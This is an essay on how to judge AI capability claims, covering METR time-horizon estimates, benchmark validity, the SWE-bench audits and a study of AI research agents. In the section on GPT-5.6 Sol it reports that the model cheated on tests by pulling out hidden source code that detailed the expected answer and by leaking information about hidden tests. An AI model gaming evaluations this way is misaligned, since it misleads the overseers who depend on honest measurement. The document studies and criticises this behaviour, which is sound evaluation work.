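2. Which people does the claim compare it with, and did they work under the same conditions?
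3. How often does it succeed?
4. How many attempts did it have, and what did they cost?
5. Which tools did it use, and how much did people guide it?
6. Who or what checked the result?
7. On what other tasks has anyone shown the same ability?

A figure can depend heavily on the answers. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published three estimates of the same ability in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the largest was more than 20 times the smallest.

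### What a time horizon measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. "Length" means how long the task takes a human expert, so the horizon measures difficulty rather than how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

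METR estimates how long each task takes people, has the model attempt it several times, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. A March post by METR (2026) on the assumptions behind the method describes a curve that we can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80 per cent horizon:

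t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours, the 80 per cent horizon is 6 hours when β is 2, 3 hours when β is 1, and about 1.2 hours when β is 0.6. The last case is close to METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent and a little over an hour at 80 per cent.

The slope is shallow partly because models occasionally fail very easy tasks. To test the effect of these failures, METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled, but its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper. Doing better on easy tasks can therefore lower the 50 per cent horizon, which is the figure people usually quote. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 12-hour estimate was also very uncertain, with a confidence interval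 of 5 to 66 hours.

A 50 per cent success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives it the same kind of task every day could see a success rate much higher or lower than 50 per cent.

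METR (2026) notes in a January post on the limitations of time horizons that some work is worth handing to a machine only if the machine succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. But a 99 per cent horizon would be very hard to measure. METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, and almost none could contain a mistake, because even a perfect model would look unreliable if 2 per cent of the tasks were broken.

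### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In its June tests, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task rules out. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

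| How METR treats the attempts with cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting the cheating attempts as failures underestimates Sol if it could have solved some of these tasks honestly. Leaving them out overestimates it if it cheated mainly when it was stuck, because that removes likely failures. It also removes all of METR's data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Counting the attempts as successes treats finding an answer key as equivalent to writing the program. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

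The suite's roughly 230 tasks covered software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Part of the problem is that none would take a person more than 30 hours, so the two larger estimates depend on extending the curve far beyond anything Sol attempted. METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with these tasks.

METR timed skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. They were new to the projects, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and someone familiar with the code would probably be faster. METR combines their times using the geometric mean, so a task that takes one person 2 hours and another 8 counts as 4 hours instead of the ordinary average of 5. METR also leaves out people who failed, so an 11-hour horizon doesn't show that Sol succeeds as often as a professional would. For most of the longer tasks, METR had no timed attempts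 and relied on estimates.

METR usually runs a model on each task six to eight times and uses the share of runs that succeed, so extra attempts don't raise the score the way they raise pass@k. The time horizon doesn't include cost, so two models with the same horizon may differ greatly in how much they cost to run. The model had tools but nobody to consult, since none of the tasks involved working with a person.

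Checking made the biggest difference in this case. Automatic scoring would have accepted many of the cheats, so METR also used language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to look for them. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

The figures are also weak evidence about other kinds of work. In the January post, METR reports that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Benchmark results may not apply even to work within AI companies. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on their staff's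 real work, which is messier than benchmark tasks.

METR still concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading systems at software and research. This conclusion has much better support than the more striking figure of "270 hours".

### Whether a test measures what its name says

Cheating is only one reason a score might not measure the intended ability. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A "reasoning" test that people can pass by remembering the answers has low construct validity, even if it is scored accurately.

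For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 per cent of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent gave evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, 32 per cent compared models with a human baseline, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

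If one model solves 82 of 100 questions and another solves 78, chance alone could easily produce that gap, so we can't conclude from it that the first model is better. A benchmark without a human baseline can't support the claim that a model is at expert level, although it may still show which of two models scores higher.

Bean and colleagues give an example of how the choice of questions can mislead. Students take the AIME without calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles problems with larger numbers. The school problems in GSM8K require reading and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a failure may come from any of the three. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but say the claim that it tests "logical reasoning" needs more justification.

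Their review covers conference papers up to 2024 and may miss benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Coding the articles also required judgement, and two experts who coded the same article agreed only moderately well. The exact percentages matter less than the finding that nearly every article had at least one weakness.

One way to check what a test measures is to compare its scores with scores on other tests. If two tests both measure reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Scores on either test should correlate less with scores on a test of something else, such as factual recall. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this approach to 56 benchmarks.

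### The SWE-bench audits

Another way to understand a capability claim is to read the test questions. SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of models' software engineering ability. Each problem describes a real bug from an open-source project, and the model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI published this version of SWE-bench in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems and kept 500.

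In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4 per cent had serious flaws, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem description, so a programmer could fix the bug and still fail the test.

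About 82 of the full 500 problems are flawed. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so much of the apparent room for improvement may not have existed.

OpenAI also found contamination in all three models it examined, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible. Its chain of thought for one of them included a detail from the software's later release notes that it needed to pass the hidden tests.

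Flawed tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two effects don't usefully cancel out. A model that has memorised the fixes can pass an unfair test that a better programmer would fail. "Solved 80 per cent of SWE-bench Verified" could accurately report the score and still be a poor guide to which model writes better code.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If only about 70 per cent of the tasks were sound, a model that passed 80 per cent must have passed some broken ones. It may have guessed an unstated requirement, or the tests may have been too weak to detect an incomplete fix.

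### Agents that could do the engineering but not the research

Automatic tests are hard to write even for bug fixes, and nobody has a good one for original research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used experts instead. An agent (a model that works through a long task using tools) was given the main question from each of two unpublished AI papers, and one of that paper's authors graded the result. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

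The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to powerful processors. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, fixed most technical problems themselves and wrote complete papers. People repaired a fault in the harness, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, but Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents did all the engineering for the research without human help.

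The authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They thought the agents had begun with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones. But the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. Another tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work, which its grader called a "proof by example" fallacy.

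The agents also received good advice and made little use of it. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about 15 rounds of revision. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness, the agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, but its research had similar weaknesses.

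This is a small study. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the team disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The study compares the agents with the standard of a leading conference, and no human researchers were given the same six days. It can't show that later models would also fail.

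A claim that a model can do a week of software work shouldn't be read as a claim that it can do a week of any work. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), came with longer and more open-ended tasks. GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

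### What a description of the mechanism adds

Knowing how developers train a model can help us predict where it will fail. Researchers correctly expected GPT-4 to decode a cipher less accurately when the message was an unlikely sentence, because they knew it had learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards strengthens whatever earns the reward, so we should expect the largest gains where a program can check the answer, and some cheating where the program checks badly. The METR results fit both expectations, although they don't prove that this training caused the cheating.

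Such predictions are only as reliable as the descriptions they are based on. Before their experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators, who knew a lot about these systems, what would happen. Ten of 12 correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't. But nine of 11 also expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of technical errors, which didn't happen.

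A description of a model's mechanism can also suggest what to test. For example, researchers who know how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds could look for sums where its rough estimate would be poor and check whether the errors were multiples of ten. The model's average score on addition would give them no particular reason to try this.

A description of a model's mechanism is most useful for judging cases that nobody has tested. There are 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 separately. Suppose two programs both get the same 1,000 of these sums right. If one looks up memorised answers to those 1,000 and the other adds, we should expect very different results on the remaining 9,000. We might be able to tell which program is which by examining their internals, but not from their scores so far.

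A description of a model's mechanism cannot invalidate a properly measured result. If a model solved 80 of 100 new problems, that remains true however it solved them. Learning how it solved them may change how many of the next 100 we expect it to solve. It may also change what we think the test measured, as contamination did for SWE-bench Verified, but that requires evidence about the specific model and test.

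A description of a model's mechanism can justify doubt about a capability claim before the model is tested, but good test evidence should then outweigh that doubt. Someone who knows how a model works might think it has a 10 per cent chance of being good at a task. She expects it to solve 90 per cent of problems if it is good at the task and 10 per cent if it isn't. The model then solves all three of the new, independent problems it is given. Each success is nine times as likely if the model is good at the task, so the three together move the odds that it is good from 9 to 1 against to 81 to 1 in favour.

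### Safety thresholds

AI companies also use capability claims to decide what precautions a model needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, defines High and Critical levels of capability in areas such as cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classes Sol and two smaller related models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. METR judged that Sol did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement because it did not believe the model could fully automate AI research.

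The description "it only predicts tokens" is irrelevant to whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because it applies both to GPT-2 and to a model that could help someone break into a computer network. If a model's output gets an attacker in, the damage is the same whether or not the model understood what it was doing.

Mistakes in measurement matter a great deal, however. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) called the ability to do software engineering tasks autonomously a key component of one of the company's risk levels at the time. Tests that reject correct programs could make a model look safer than it is, and contamination could make it look more dangerous. Testers also can't try some dangerous tasks directly, such as attacking a real power grid, so they use safer substitutes. Detailed evidence about how the model works can help them judge whether success on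 a substitute would carry over to the real task.
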